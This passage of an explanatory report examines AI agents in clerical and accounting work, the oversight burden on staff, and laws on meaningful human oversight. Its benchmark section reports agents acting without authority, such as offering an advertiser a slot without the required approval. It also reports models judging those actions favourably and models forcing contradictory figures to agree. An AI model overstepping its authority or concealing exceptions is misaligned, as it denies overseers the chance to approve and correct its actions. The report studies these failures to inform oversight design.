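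The trace also started from GitHub's refusal. If AutoPR had been permitted to edit the file, the change would have gone through with no error message to follow. The method can help staff understand exceptions, but it does little to find errors nobody has noticed.

### A bot and an agent on the same portal

Schulz and colleagues directly compared a bot and an agent on the real clerical task of fetching breast-scan reports. Both programs processed the same 69 patients twice, a week apart. Each program had to decide whether to download each document listed in the laboratory's portal, making 456 decisions over the two rounds.

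| | Bot | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 98.9% | 96.5% |
| Wrong decisions | 5 | 16 |
| Seconds per patient | 16 | 207 |
| Cost per report | $0.030 | $0.187 |

The bot was more accurate than the agent, about 13 times faster and about six times cheaper. It was also more consistent. The agent missed five of the 71 reports in the first round and none in the second, although the patients and the portal were the same. The researchers have not explained the difference. The bot's errors were easier to handle because they stopped once the programmers corrected the step that caused them.

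The cost difference was only 16 cents a report, or roughly $22 over the whole experiment. If the laboratory had redesigned its portal, an hour of a programmer's time to repair the bot would probably have cost more. But the portal did not change during the study, so the experiment never tested the main advantage people claim for agents. Schulz and colleagues also tested only one portal and used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model from 2025. Their result is a good reason to use a bot for a repetitive task on a stable screen, but it is weak evidence about what a strong model can do with messier work.

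### Stronger models on accounting work

GPT-4 averaged 85% across four professional accounting exams in 2023, according to *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026). The paper introduces a test that is closer to accountants' daily work. Accountants created ten fictional companies at the end of a month, each with its own accounts, spreadsheets and documents, and wrote 160 tasks, such as reconciling two ledgers or posting supplier bills. The agent gets a short request and has to find the relevant files itself. A language model grades the result against about 14 criteria per task, and agreed with human experts on 97% of them. Mercor, which sells AI training data, built the test with Ramp, which has its own accounting agent.

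In July 2026, Claude Fable 5, the best of nine models, met 56.4% of the criteria. By late November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranked Gemini 4 Argon first with 71.5%, just ahead of Fable 5.2 with 70.4%. Some of this rise may come from a change in the test, which now has 100 tasks, but the models have clearly improved.

Getting every part of a task right is much harder. In July, no model fully solved more than 21.5% of the tasks even once in eight attempts, and none solved more than 2.6% every time. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Accounting* still concludes that agents cannot reliably close a company's books, because even the best ones fully complete only a small share of tasks on the first try. However, the researchers deliberately made the tasks hard by choosing material on which three earlier models had scored badly, so the figures don't indicate how often an agent would get an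 ordinary invoice wrong.

Benchek and colleagues classified 74 poor results from the three best models. Reasoning errors accounted for 59% to 79% of them, depending on the model, and none came from failing to use the software. The agents usually found the right documents and often worked out the right intermediate figures, but then applied the wrong rule. For example, Fable 5 treated a programme director's report as a donor's written permission and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted.

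In another task, Muse Spark 1.1 had to reconcile a law firm's record of the costs it had paid on clients' behalf. The record and the main accounts both showed a balance of zero, so the agent reported that they agreed. It missed $23,500 in lawyers' fees that the firm had put in the wrong account. An automatic comparison of the two balances would have missed the fees too.

### Errors that an automatic check can make worse

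*FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) asked models to build a balance sheet from a bundle of invoices, contracts and bank statements. The best of six models got 46% of the balance sheets exactly right. Most of the six were small or are now old, so the score matters less than the way they failed. In one set of tests, 52% of the entries with the right account and amount cited the wrong documents, and telling the model to be more careful with citations barely changed this. A reviewer who opened the cited documents would find that they didn't support the figure and would have to look for the ones that did.

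The models were also bad at adding up their own entries. DeepSeek Chat's entries would have produced the right balance sheet 47% of the time if ordinary ledger software had totaled them, but the balance sheets it reported were right only 7% of the time. Tumpati and colleagues sent the differences back to the models for correction, which raised the share of correct balance sheets by 30 to 33 percentage points in three model families.

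But some of the bundles contained contradictions, such as an invoice whose lines did not add up to its total. The right response was to report the problem and not produce a balance sheet. With the feedback, smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying these contradictions. Telling a model that the totals disagree may push it to make them agree. A firm that adds such a check could therefore fix many arithmetic errors but miss some of the exceptions it most needs to see.

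Fixed rules may do some of this checking better than an AI agent. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) planted errors in the tax records of fictional Brazilian companies. They counted each missed error as the fine and tax the company could expect to pay, and each false alarm as 250 reais of staff time. With clean documents, mistakes cost an average of 108 reais per company for the best set of rules and 5,699 for the best agent. With badly scanned documents, the averages were closer, at 4,937 and 5,986 reais.

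In a later test on 60 companies, adding an agent to the rules caught nine more real errors and raised 123 false alarms. Using the same model only to read the scanned pages, and leaving the checking to the rules, worked better. This cost less than combining the rules with an agent for 54 of the companies and more for none. Theodoro and Theodoro call these results exploratory because a check on their scoring system failed. The rules also had an advantage because the planted errors came from a fixed list, unlike a real company's errors. Still, using AI to read documents and rules to check them seems a sensible default wherever a firm can write the rules down.

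### Acting without authority

An agent can do the clerical work correctly and still make a decision that belongs to someone else. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a simulated working day in one of 60 occupations, with other AI models playing their coworkers. The 100 tasks were technically easy, and the agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work, but they passed only 69.7% of the checks that depended on other people, such as whether the agent waited for approval.

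The best model, Astra 6.2, completed 84% of the tasks at least once in three attempts and 50% in all three. In one task it played a television programming director who had to reschedule a local show. It updated the listings and told the right people, but in two of its three attempts it also offered an advertiser a new slot before the sales manager had agreed. The advertiser's contract, which was in the model's files, required approval for this. When given more time to reason, models failed to take required actions 30% less often, but took actions they should not have taken only 10% less often.

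Barres and colleagues then asked five models to judge completed working days without seeing the list of checks. Four of the five found fault with fewer than half of the days that had failed. The models judged the two days with the unapproved offer 30 times in all, and gave a favourable verdict every time. In 19 of those verdicts, the model described the offer and approved of it. A model that judged its own actions this way would put *p* close to zero in the cases where it was exceeding its authority, so the escalation rule would not stop it.

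Mercor also built this test and kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. Human professionals who tried the same jobs did worse than the average agent on technical work and about the same on discretion, though they were new to the company and worked against a clock running at eight times normal speed. The results therefore don't show that agents are less trustworthy than new employees.

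*Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* includes its developers' catalogue of agents, some of which match payments to invoices, even when a payment is partial or covers several invoices. The catalogue describes what the agents are for but doesn't measure how often they succeed. Matching payments is a promising use for agents because the answer is often in the records. If a customer pays $4,700 and owes three invoices for $2,000, $1,500 and $1,200, an agent can match the payment to all three.

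The lamp billed at 23.00 is harder. An agent can search for an email in which the buyer accepted the new price, but if it finds none, it has to ask the buyer. Disputed payments can also be difficult, because their rules are long and connected. On τ³-Banking, a test of customer-support work that includes disputes and draws on more than 700 policy documents, the best score Mercor reports is 59.8%.

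### Whether agents know when to ask

In early 2026 the leading models were poor at noticing missing information and asking for it. *HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) used database questions and programming tasks, and removed or obscured several facts that the agent needed. One question asked about "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only relevant questions. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database questions in three tries when it had all the facts, but 39.3% when it had to notice what was missing and ask. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%, and asked about less than a quarter of the gaps.

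Asking an agent to list its questions before it starts would not help much. In tests by Trinh and colleagues at Scale AI, Opus 4.6 identified 11% of the gaps when it could see only the task description and 61% when it could explore the database. Likewise, an invoice agent may not discover that two orders match an invoice until it searches for one. The researchers also trained a smaller model to ask better questions, and it improved on both kinds of task, so the weakness is probably not permanent.

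Newer models still rarely ask clarifying questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents on computer tasks for simulated users who left out some of their requirements. On requests for information, where most of the omissions were, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. Across all models and tasks, only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already said.

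AI agents can avoid some bad results by asking questions, provided someone answers. In *Ambig-DS* (2026), data-analysis agents worked on tasks with an unclear objective. Between 16% and 62% of runs ended in a result that looked valid but was wrong or made no real attempt at the task. When the agents could ask questions, the share that pursued the wrong objective fell to 4% or less for every model, although weaker models still submitted results that made no real attempt. Asking seems to be less effective at preventing broken rules. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that answering agents' questions would raise task completion by about 15 percentage points when the goal is unclear, but would raise compliance by only 4.5 points when the missing information is a constraint on how to do the work. Payment limits and approval rules are such constraints, so a firm should state them at the start instead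 of relying on the agent to ask.

Clear instructions make a large difference. On tasks that required action, agents in *PersonaCUABench* asked a question in 78% of cases when the user had told them to check first, and in 16% when the user had told them to go ahead. Even when told to check first, they did not ask in about one case in five. For the most important limits, ordinary software can block the action until a person approves it, whatever the agent decides. In Sohail and Haider's test, such permission and workspace controls stopped every violation they were meant to stop. A firm can block payments over $10,000 or changes to a supplier's bank details in this way. Such rules would not have stopped the agent from choosing between two identical lamp orders unless someone had foreseen that case and written a rule for it.

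## What overseeing AI agents demands of staff

Staff have to answer when an agent asks before acting, and release large payments when a rule blocks them. Both tasks add to the oversight burden, meaning the time, attention and responsibility that automation still requires of people. The daily work of overseeing agents can be divided into approving actions, checking outputs, correcting errors, answering questions, switching between agents and being answerable for the results.

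Suppose an accounts clerk oversees several agents that process invoices. All the figures in the table are assumptions.

| Part of the work | One day's load | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Approving actions | 40 payments over the limit, 2 minutes each | 80 |
| Checking outputs | 50 completed invoices, 2 minutes each | 100 |
| Correcting errors | 3 wrong entries, 20 minutes each | 60 |
| Answering questions | 15 questions, 4 minutes each | 60 |
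| Switching between agents | 15 interruptions, 3 minutes each to resume the earlier task | 45 |
| Being answerable | Explaining a wrong payment if one comes to light | Not counted |
| Total | | 345 |

The clerk is busy for nearly six hours, but the software may log only the 140 minutes she spends on approvals and answers. A manager who relied on the log might think the clerk could oversee three times as many agents.

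### What job descriptions and budgets cover

Approving agents' work is the oversight task most likely to be in someone's job description. BNY, a large American bank, uses AI agents that it calls digital employees. They have logins, performance reviews and human managers, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). HR Grapevine (2025) describes one that finds a flaw in the bank's code, writes a fix and submits it to a manager for approval. BNY also planned to let agents contact their managers directly to escalate issues, which would make answering questions part of the managers' work.

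Companies usually assign responsibility for results to someone much more senior than the staff who oversee AI agents. The accounting and consulting firm KPMG (2026) asked executives who was accountable for business decisions that AI informed or carried out. Of those asked, 34% said a named top executive, 32% said the chief executive or executive committee, and only 14% said the head of a business unit. These senior people are unlikely to have seen an invoice that went wrong, and the clerk who approved it may still get the blame.

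Checking and correcting are less visible. In a survey by Workday (2026), which sells personnel and finance software, 89% of organisations had updated fewer than half of their roles to reflect AI, so many people probably check AI output without it being in their job descriptions. Firms seem to budget mainly for the software. In September 2026, KPMG reported that 74% of leaders required a cost review before approving an AI project and 43% of organisations enforced budgets for computing use or tokens, the fragments of text by which AI companies charge. Of these controls, only the cost review can include staff time. Few firms are likely to budget for the time staff spend switching between agents, because hardly anyone records it.

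### Time lost to correcting AI output

In Workday's survey, employees spent nearly 40% of the time AI saved them on correcting errors, rewriting content and verifying outputs. About 85% said that AI saved them one to seven hours a week. Hanover Research conducted the survey in November 2025 among 3,200 full-time employees who used AI at organisations with at least $100 million in annual revenue.

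The survey still implies that AI saves time overall. HRD's *AI productivity gains offset by rework costs, study finds* reports that roughly 37% of the time saved is lost to rework, and that highly engaged users spend about a week and a half a year fixing AI output. That is 60 hours, or around 3% of a working year. If those 60 hours are 37% of the time these users saved, they saved about 160 hours before rework and about 100 after it.

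These findings all rely on respondents' own estimates of how long a task would have taken without AI and how much of the time saved they then lost. Workday also has a commercial interest in the results, since it blames "generic" and "one-size-fits-all" tools and sells an alternative. The respondents had many kinds of jobs, so their rework may have been mostly redrafting text, which is unlike finding a wrong order number in a ledger.

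The rework figure includes both checking and correcting, so it is hard to predict how it will change. Better AI should reduce corrections, but people who read everything will spend just as long reading. Among daily users, 77% said they reviewed AI-generated work at least as carefully as work done by people. Training might help them check faster, but only 37% of the employees with the most rework said they were getting any.

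### Fatigue and a fuller working day

Boston Consulting Group surveyed 1,488 full-time American workers to study the mental effort of supervising AI, according to *‘AI brain fry’ is real* (Rogelberg, 2026). Those whose AI work needed a high level of oversight reported 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload. Self-reported productivity was higher among people using up to three AI tools, but fell sharply among those using four or more.

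BCG calls the resulting exhaustion "brain fry". The Work Forward's *AI Brain Fry*, which draws on an interview with one of the researchers, reports that it affects 14% of workers and that those affected make 39% more major errors. According to Rogelberg, 34% of the people affected intended to leave their employer, compared with 25% of the others.

This survey recorded workers' own impressions and did not test their performance. It also can't show that overseeing AI caused the fatigue. Heavy workloads may lead people to use more tools, and tired people may find any tool more demanding. This objection applies especially to the result about four or more tools.

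The survey is also difficult to apply to back-office work for another reason. Rogelberg's description of it gives reading and interpreting text from a language model as an example of high oversight, and an agent completing administrative tasks as an example of low oversight. An invoice agent that nobody checks would therefore cause little fatigue. The results are more relevant to the clerk in the table, who has to read what the agents did. Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (2026) reports that workers using several tools or overseeing several agents were most at risk.

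In a field study at the University of California, Berkeley, Xingqi Maggie Ye spent eight months observing an American technology company with 200 employees and conducted more than 40 interviews. In an interview with Counts, she said employees took on tasks that would once have belonged to someone else and sent prompts to AI tools during lunch or in the evening. They also kept several pieces of work going at once, sometimes with multiple agents running in the background. They often enjoyed this at the time, but some felt busier and more stretched when they looked back on it.

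Ye's study shows how this happened better than a survey could, because she watched people work. But she and her co-author, Aruna Ranganathan, did not measure workload, and they studied a single company where employees could choose to do more. A claims clerk with a fixed queue has less freedom to expand her job, although her manager can still add to it. In Workday's survey, 32% said time saved with AI went towards a bigger workload.

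### What happened when programmers doubled their output

The best measurements of review work come from software development. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined a medium-sized software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their output with AI within a year. The company measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague normally reviews before the firm adopts them. The study covered 196,212 pull requests and the records of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

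The company reached its target in the tenth month. Over the same period, human review became less common and more superficial.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share that people approved without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
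| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so the load per reviewer doubled. The median change also lengthened from 35 lines to 61, so the amount to read grew even more than the number of pull requests.

Reviewers did at least as much work as before, but there were 310 pull requests for every 100 before the increase. Based on the shares in the table, the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

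Careful review also became slower. Before the increase, the slowest tenth of pull requests with written comments took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold rose to 114 hours at the peak and was still about 73 in 2026. Delays across the company fell, but He and colleagues found that this was because more pull requests skipped careful human review.

The study also found that developers were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and that the share of their activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. This fits what Ye saw, and it comes from time-stamped records rather than people's impressions. He and colleagues estimate that extra days account for at most a fifth of the gain in output, so working longer was not the main reason the developers' output doubled.

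It is less clear whether the thinner review did any harm. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Perhaps some of the old reviews had added little. But these measures miss undiscovered faults and code that will be hard to maintain. The changes in review were also measured by a simple before-and-after comparison at one company, which was unusually keen on AI and did not limit what staff spent on it.

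*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a larger study of public code from 224 organisations' AI projects on GitHub, suggests that the pattern extends beyond this company. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with it. But the difference disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so it may have had more to do with who was using AI than with AI itself. Among accounts running fleets of agents, the review rate fell below 30%, though it was only about 50% for those accounts in early 2024, before agents were in use.

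### What carries over to office work

The lesson about review capacity applies to office work, but the cause of the overload would be different. AI let programmers write more code, whereas an accounts department that receives 10,000 invoices a month will still receive 10,000 however fast its agents work. Each reviewer's load would double if the firm halved the number of reviewers, or if it also gave them the output of a second department. Agents can also create new work to check, such as payment reminders and disputes that clerks never had time to send.

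Errors in office work are harder to test for automatically than errors in software. Programmers can run a change against thousands of tests before adopting it, and can often undo it within minutes. An invoice charged to the wrong department may pass every test and stay in the accounts until the end of the year. If money is sent to the wrong supplier, recovering it depends on the supplier's cooperation.

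An accounts department could count reversed entries and recovered payments, much as He and colleagues counted reversed changes. But a low count, like a low exception rate, may only mean that nobody checked for errors. The department would also find it harder to tell whether reviewers had become less thorough, because the record of a payment approval is often just a name and a time.

However, many office cases are much easier to review than code. A clerk can compare an invoice with its order in two minutes, while a programmer may need to work out how a change affects the rest of a program. An office that shows its clerks the right documents could probably manage a larger increase per person than the software company did.

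### A bank, an insurer and a reversal

ABA Banking Journal's *From process efficiency to ‘digital employees’* (2025) reports that human employees at BNY review the work of its AI agents, and quotes the chief executive, Robin Vince, as saying that the bank has more than 100 agents. One of the agents' jobs is to repair payment instructions that lack key details, a typical business exception. InvestmentNews' *BNY, Goldman double down on tech with 'digital employees' and AI agents* (2026) reports that by February 2026 BNY had 134 agents and about 48,100 human staff, and that the agents were doing work that people had done a year earlier.

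Microsoft, which supplies some of BNY's AI, says the people who used to repair payments by hand at the bank now analyse data quality. If so, they have moved from fixing exceptions to preventing them, as some clerks at KAS Bank did. BNY has said that AI will not affect its headcount. However, the published accounts don't give the share of payments that still reach a person or how long reviews take. The ratio of 134 agents to 48,100 people doesn't show how much review work remains either, because one agent may handle a handful of cases a day or thousands.

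The management structure also doesn't show who reviews the agents' work. Picker and Shah (2026), in *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps*, report that the bank's head of payment operations oversees nine digital employees as well as thousands of people. Someone with that job can be answerable for what the agents do, but is unlikely to check individual payments.

The insurer Allianz processed 49.7% of its German pet insurance claims fully automatically in 2025 and paid simple claims within a few hours, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. The other half presumably needed a person at some stage. The software sends a claim to a human expert when a detail is uncertain, such as a date or a policy number.

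In Australia, Allianz uses seven AI agents to prepare claims for food that spoiled during a power cut. The agents check the policy and the weather, look for signs of fraud, and calculate a payment. A claims professional then decides every claim. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* says that a claim can reach this human review within five minutes of filing, and that the system has cut processing and settlement time by 80%. Experienced claims handlers deal with possible rejections, and staff receive training in how to challenge the agents' recommendations.

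This seems to have gone well for customers, who used to wait several days because staff were busy with more serious storm damage. The division of work also makes sense because most of these claims are for less than 500 Australian dollars and the more damaging mistake is often a wrongful refusal. But the 80% refers to the time taken to process a claim, not the time staff spend on it, and Allianz gives no staffing figures. If a storm produced 5,000 claims and each approval took two minutes, staff would need 167 hours, or about a month's work for one person. That is manageable, but the time would rise in proportion to the number of claims, however good the agents became.

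The clearest reversal happened in a call centre rather than a back office. American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure* reports that in July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia told its union it would cut 90 roles, 45 of them because of a new voice bot. According to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*, the bank said the bot had reduced calls by about 2,000 a week, while the union said calls were rising. The Market Online reports that managers arranged overtime and put team leaders back on the phones. The bank apologised in August and let the 45 employees stay. HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs* quotes the bank as saying that "the roles were not redundant" and reports its admission that its assessment had not considered everything relevant.

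Even the bank's own figure was a weak reason for cutting 45 jobs. For 45 people working five days, 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls each per day. Unless the calls were very long or the staff spent most of their time on other tasks, fewer people could have handled them. As with the invoice bot, the number of cases removed was a poor measure of the hours saved.

Other companies have brought people back. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts* (Bussewitz, 2026) reports that Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after its AI quality-control tools performed worse than expected. Bussewitz says it is hard to know how common such reversals are. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) mentions studies in which about a third of companies that tried to replace workers with AI had rehired some of them or regretted the decision, but regret is much weaker evidence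 than rehiring. The most relevant point for the back office may be that companies often document their bookkeeping and data-processing procedures poorly, as experts told Bussewitz, and so may not discover what a clerk was doing until she has left.

### How firms restrict agents

One way to limit the need for checking is to keep agents away from decisions where a mistake would be serious. In KPMG's survey for the third quarter of 2026, 49% of organisations had defined high-risk situations in which AI may not make decisions on its own. Some of the others may have had no agents to restrict, since only 62% of organisations were building, testing or deploying them. KPMG does not report how far the two groups overlap, but at most about four in five of the organisations working with agents had such a ban.

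It is hard to tell whether bans are becoming more common. Cybersecurity Dive reported 43% in an earlier KPMG survey, but the questions have changed over time. The survey for the last quarter of 2025 covered only 130 executives, according to KPMG, and with samples that small, a difference of six percentage points could easily be due to chance. KPMG also sells advice on governing AI, and executives may describe rules that their staff don't follow.

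Another common restriction is human review of agents' output. In the third quarter of 2025, KPMG (2025) found that 61% of respondents were not yet comfortable with autonomous agents and would require human oversight, up from 45% a quarter earlier. By the second quarter of 2026, the most popular approach, at 52%, was to have a person validate the agent's outputs without overseeing each action.

These restrictions create different kinds of work. A ban on autonomous decisions leaves people to approve the high-risk cases or handle them from the beginning. Validating outputs requires fewer interruptions than approving every step, but the reviewer may see an error only after the agent has acted on it. This delay is acceptable for a draft report but much less so for a payment. If an agent sends 500 payments, a clerk who checks them the next morning can find the wrong ones but may not be able to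 stop them.

### Whether the burden is temporary

Supporters of AI agents can reply that all of this is typical of an early phase. The invoice bot described earlier went from 60% to 95% accuracy in six months, and leading agents have improved quickly on accounting tests. Staff also learn which outputs to distrust. In the BCG survey, brain fry was less common where managers provided training and support.

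Better agents should reduce some of the work. If an agent's error rate fell from 3% to 0.5%, below the 1.25% threshold in the earlier escalation example, the firm could reasonably stop reviewing most of its invoices. It would also have fewer errors to correct and probably fewer questions to answer.

But firms tend to give better agents more to do. Suppose a clerk oversees an agent that processes 1,000 invoices a month and gets 3% of them wrong. If the error rate falls to 1% but the workload rises to 4,000 invoices, the number of errors rises from 30 to 40. Firms may already be expanding agents' work in this way. In KPMG's survey, the share of organisations developing or deploying systems of several agents rose from 6% to 25% in a single quarter, though the jump may partly reflect a change in the sample or the question.

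Errors also take longer to find as they become rarer. At two minutes an invoice, a clerk who catches every error finds one about every 67 minutes when the error rate is 3%, and one about every 11 hours when it is 0.3%. The firm can save her time by checking fewer invoices, but it then needs another way to know whether the rate is still 0.3%, particularly after changing models.

Another possible way to reduce the checking staff must do is to give it to AI, which software developers have already tried widely. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that difficulties with volume persisted when AI was used for review. Its evidence is correlational, and the interviews suggest that teams may adopt AI review because they already have too much to read. But AI review also creates some work, since 89% of developers said they checked whether the AI's comments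 were valid.

The results from He and colleagues partly support both sides. Delays in careful review shrank after their peak, so part of the problem may have been a difficult transition. But ten months after the mandate, and after the release of several stronger models, careful review was still slower than before and covered a much smaller share of the work. The researchers say longer observation is needed to know whether the shift in review will last.

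The reply is therefore probably right about the work per case, but much less certain to be right about the total. Corrections and questions should become less frequent as agents improve, while the time spent checking will depend mainly on how much review a firm decides it can skip. Staff may remain just as answerable for the results. A claims manager whose agents make one mistake in 1,000 cases still has to explain that mistake to the customer, and may know less about the case than she would have if her own staff had handled it.

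## When human oversight is meaningful

A manager who has to explain an agent's mistake may never have had a realistic chance to prevent it. Oversight is meaningful when the reviewer has the authority, information, competence and time to change the outcome, is under no pressure to agree with the software, and does change the outcome when it is wrong. Nominal oversight is formal review that could not, or does not, change outcomes, though it can leave the same entries in an approval log as meaningful oversight.

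### Five conditions

Suppose an agent prepares a payment of $18,400 to a lamp supplier. The invoice is genuine, but last week a fraudster posing as the supplier emailed new bank details, and the agent updated the supplier's record. A clerk has to approve the payment before the money goes out. If she calls the supplier on the number the firm has always used, she will discover the fraud.

A reviewer needs the authority to act on what she finds. If the software lets her only approve a payment or add a comment, and the payment goes out at four o'clock regardless, the firm will lose the money even if she correctly identifies a problem.

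She also needs the relevant facts. Her screen may correctly show the supplier's name, the amount and a green tick because the invoice matches the order, yet not show that the bank account has changed.

A new employee may have the relevant facts but lack the competence to use them. She might see that the bank details have changed, read the email and find it convincing, because nobody has taught her to confirm new details by phone.

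An experienced clerk would know to call to check. But if she has to approve 400 payments in two hours, she has an average of 18 seconds for each, and the call takes ten minutes.

Finally, she has to be free from pressure to agree. Suppose her manager ranks staff by the number of payments they release, and last month he reprimanded her for delaying one that turned out to be genuine. She knows that most changes of bank details are honest and that she will have to justify any delay, so she approves the payment without phoning to check.

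The time and expertise a reviewer needs depend on the case. Two minutes is enough to compare an invoice with an order, but not to decide whether someone was too ill to work. Better information can also make up for a lack of time. If the software put the three payments with new bank details at the top of the clerk's list, she could make three calls in half an hour and still have 90 minutes for the other 397 payments.

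Even a reviewer who meets all five conditions may trust the software too much. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter describes oversight "at its most basic" as the power to intervene or overrule, and complains that too many people see oversight as a panacea.

### Accountability and appeal

Accountability means that someone answers for the result, whether or not they reviewed it. An executive such as BNY's head of payment operations can be accountable for agents' work without looking at a single payment. An outsourced reviewer, by contrast, may check every payment but never hear about the errors she missed. Making an executive accountable is still useful because executives decide how many reviewers to employ, but it does not stop a wrong payment on the day it is made.

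An appeal corrects a decision only after it has done some harm, and only if the affected person complains, which few people do. PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that American health insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. Some of the other customers presumably accepted the denial as correct, but others may not have understood it or had the energy to fight it. A firm that relies on appeals to find its errors therefore leaves the checking to its customers, much as Robodebt left it to people on benefits.

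### What the law requires

The oldest of the main rules is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal effects for them or affect them to a similar degree. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented, but even then the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision.

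Article 22 applies to solely automated decisions. Under guidelines that European data protection regulators finalised in 2018, a firm cannot avoid it just by having an employee click "approve". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, even if one of the lender's employees formally makes the final decision.

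The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 sets a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the use of software to evaluate someone's personal characteristics. The Act does not define "meaningful", but lets ministers make regulations on the point.

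The same Act relaxed the old restrictions, so British firms may now leave most significant decisions to software, with stricter limits where sensitive data such as health records are involved. They must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A firm with a token reviewer may still be allowed to automate the decision, but it breaks the law if it omits these safeguards because it wrongly thinks the reviewer counts as meaningful human involvement.

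Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, detect anomalies, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a system's output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system. Article 26 requires firms that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

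These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay as part of a plan to simplify digital rules (Euronews, 2025). The EU adopted the delay in July 2026 in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which took effect on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or access to essential services, as 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028.

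Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by then, and it covers quality management. Firms preparing for 2027 therefore have no official standard for human oversight to follow.

None of the three laws sets a minimum time for a review or limits how many cases an employer may give a reviewer. The texts or the official guidance cover authority, information and competence explicitly, but cover time and pressure only indirectly, through words such as "support" and "meaningful". Article 14 also puts its duties mainly on the provider, which cannot control how many cases its customer sends to each clerk.

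Routine invoice work mostly falls outside these rules. A decision to pay a company for desk lamps is not a decision about a person, and bookkeeping is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses. The firm may still want meaningful review to protect its money.

Euronews lists analysing CVs and assessing loan applications among the high-risk uses under the EU AI Act, which also include public authorities' use of AI to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. For insurance, the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health policies, so software that only decides claims may fall outside it. Refusing a claim could still be a significant decision under Article 22 of the GDPR.

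The AI Act also does not cover software that only follows rules written by people, but Article 22 applies to automated processing of any kind. A European scheme that averaged incomes as Robodebt did could therefore fall outside the AI Act and still be subject to data protection law.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

It is hard to judge whether human oversight at the American health insurer Cigna was meaningful, because its reviewers were doctors with the formal power to decide and the company has a serious argument that they had little to review.

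Cigna calls the process PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". When a doctor bills for certain tests or treatments, software compares the procedure with the patient's diagnosis code. If the diagnosis is on Cigna's list for that procedure, the software pays the claim. If not, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor who works for Cigna, to sign the denial.

In March 2023, the investigative news organisation ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, based on internal documents and interviews with former employees. The documents showed that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 denials took about ten seconds.

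One Cigna medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, according to ProPublica's reading of the company's internal records. If she had worked full-time on nothing else, for about 320 hours, she would have had less than ten seconds for each claim. This calculation does not use the 1.2-second average, which Cigna disputes.

Cigna says the reporting misrepresents a simple process. In its undated reply, Cigna says it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost procedures, after treatment, and automatically pays 94% of the claims it checks this way. Doctors can resubmit a denied claim with a corrected code, and providers in Cigna's network should not bill the patient for a denied service. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports the company's position that physicians review the mismatched claims individually, in groups of no more than 50.

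Some of these points are relevant to how much harm the process did but not to whether the review was meaningful. For example, the 94% is the straight-through processing rate, the share of claims that no medical director had to look at. It gives no information about how doctors handled the other 6%.

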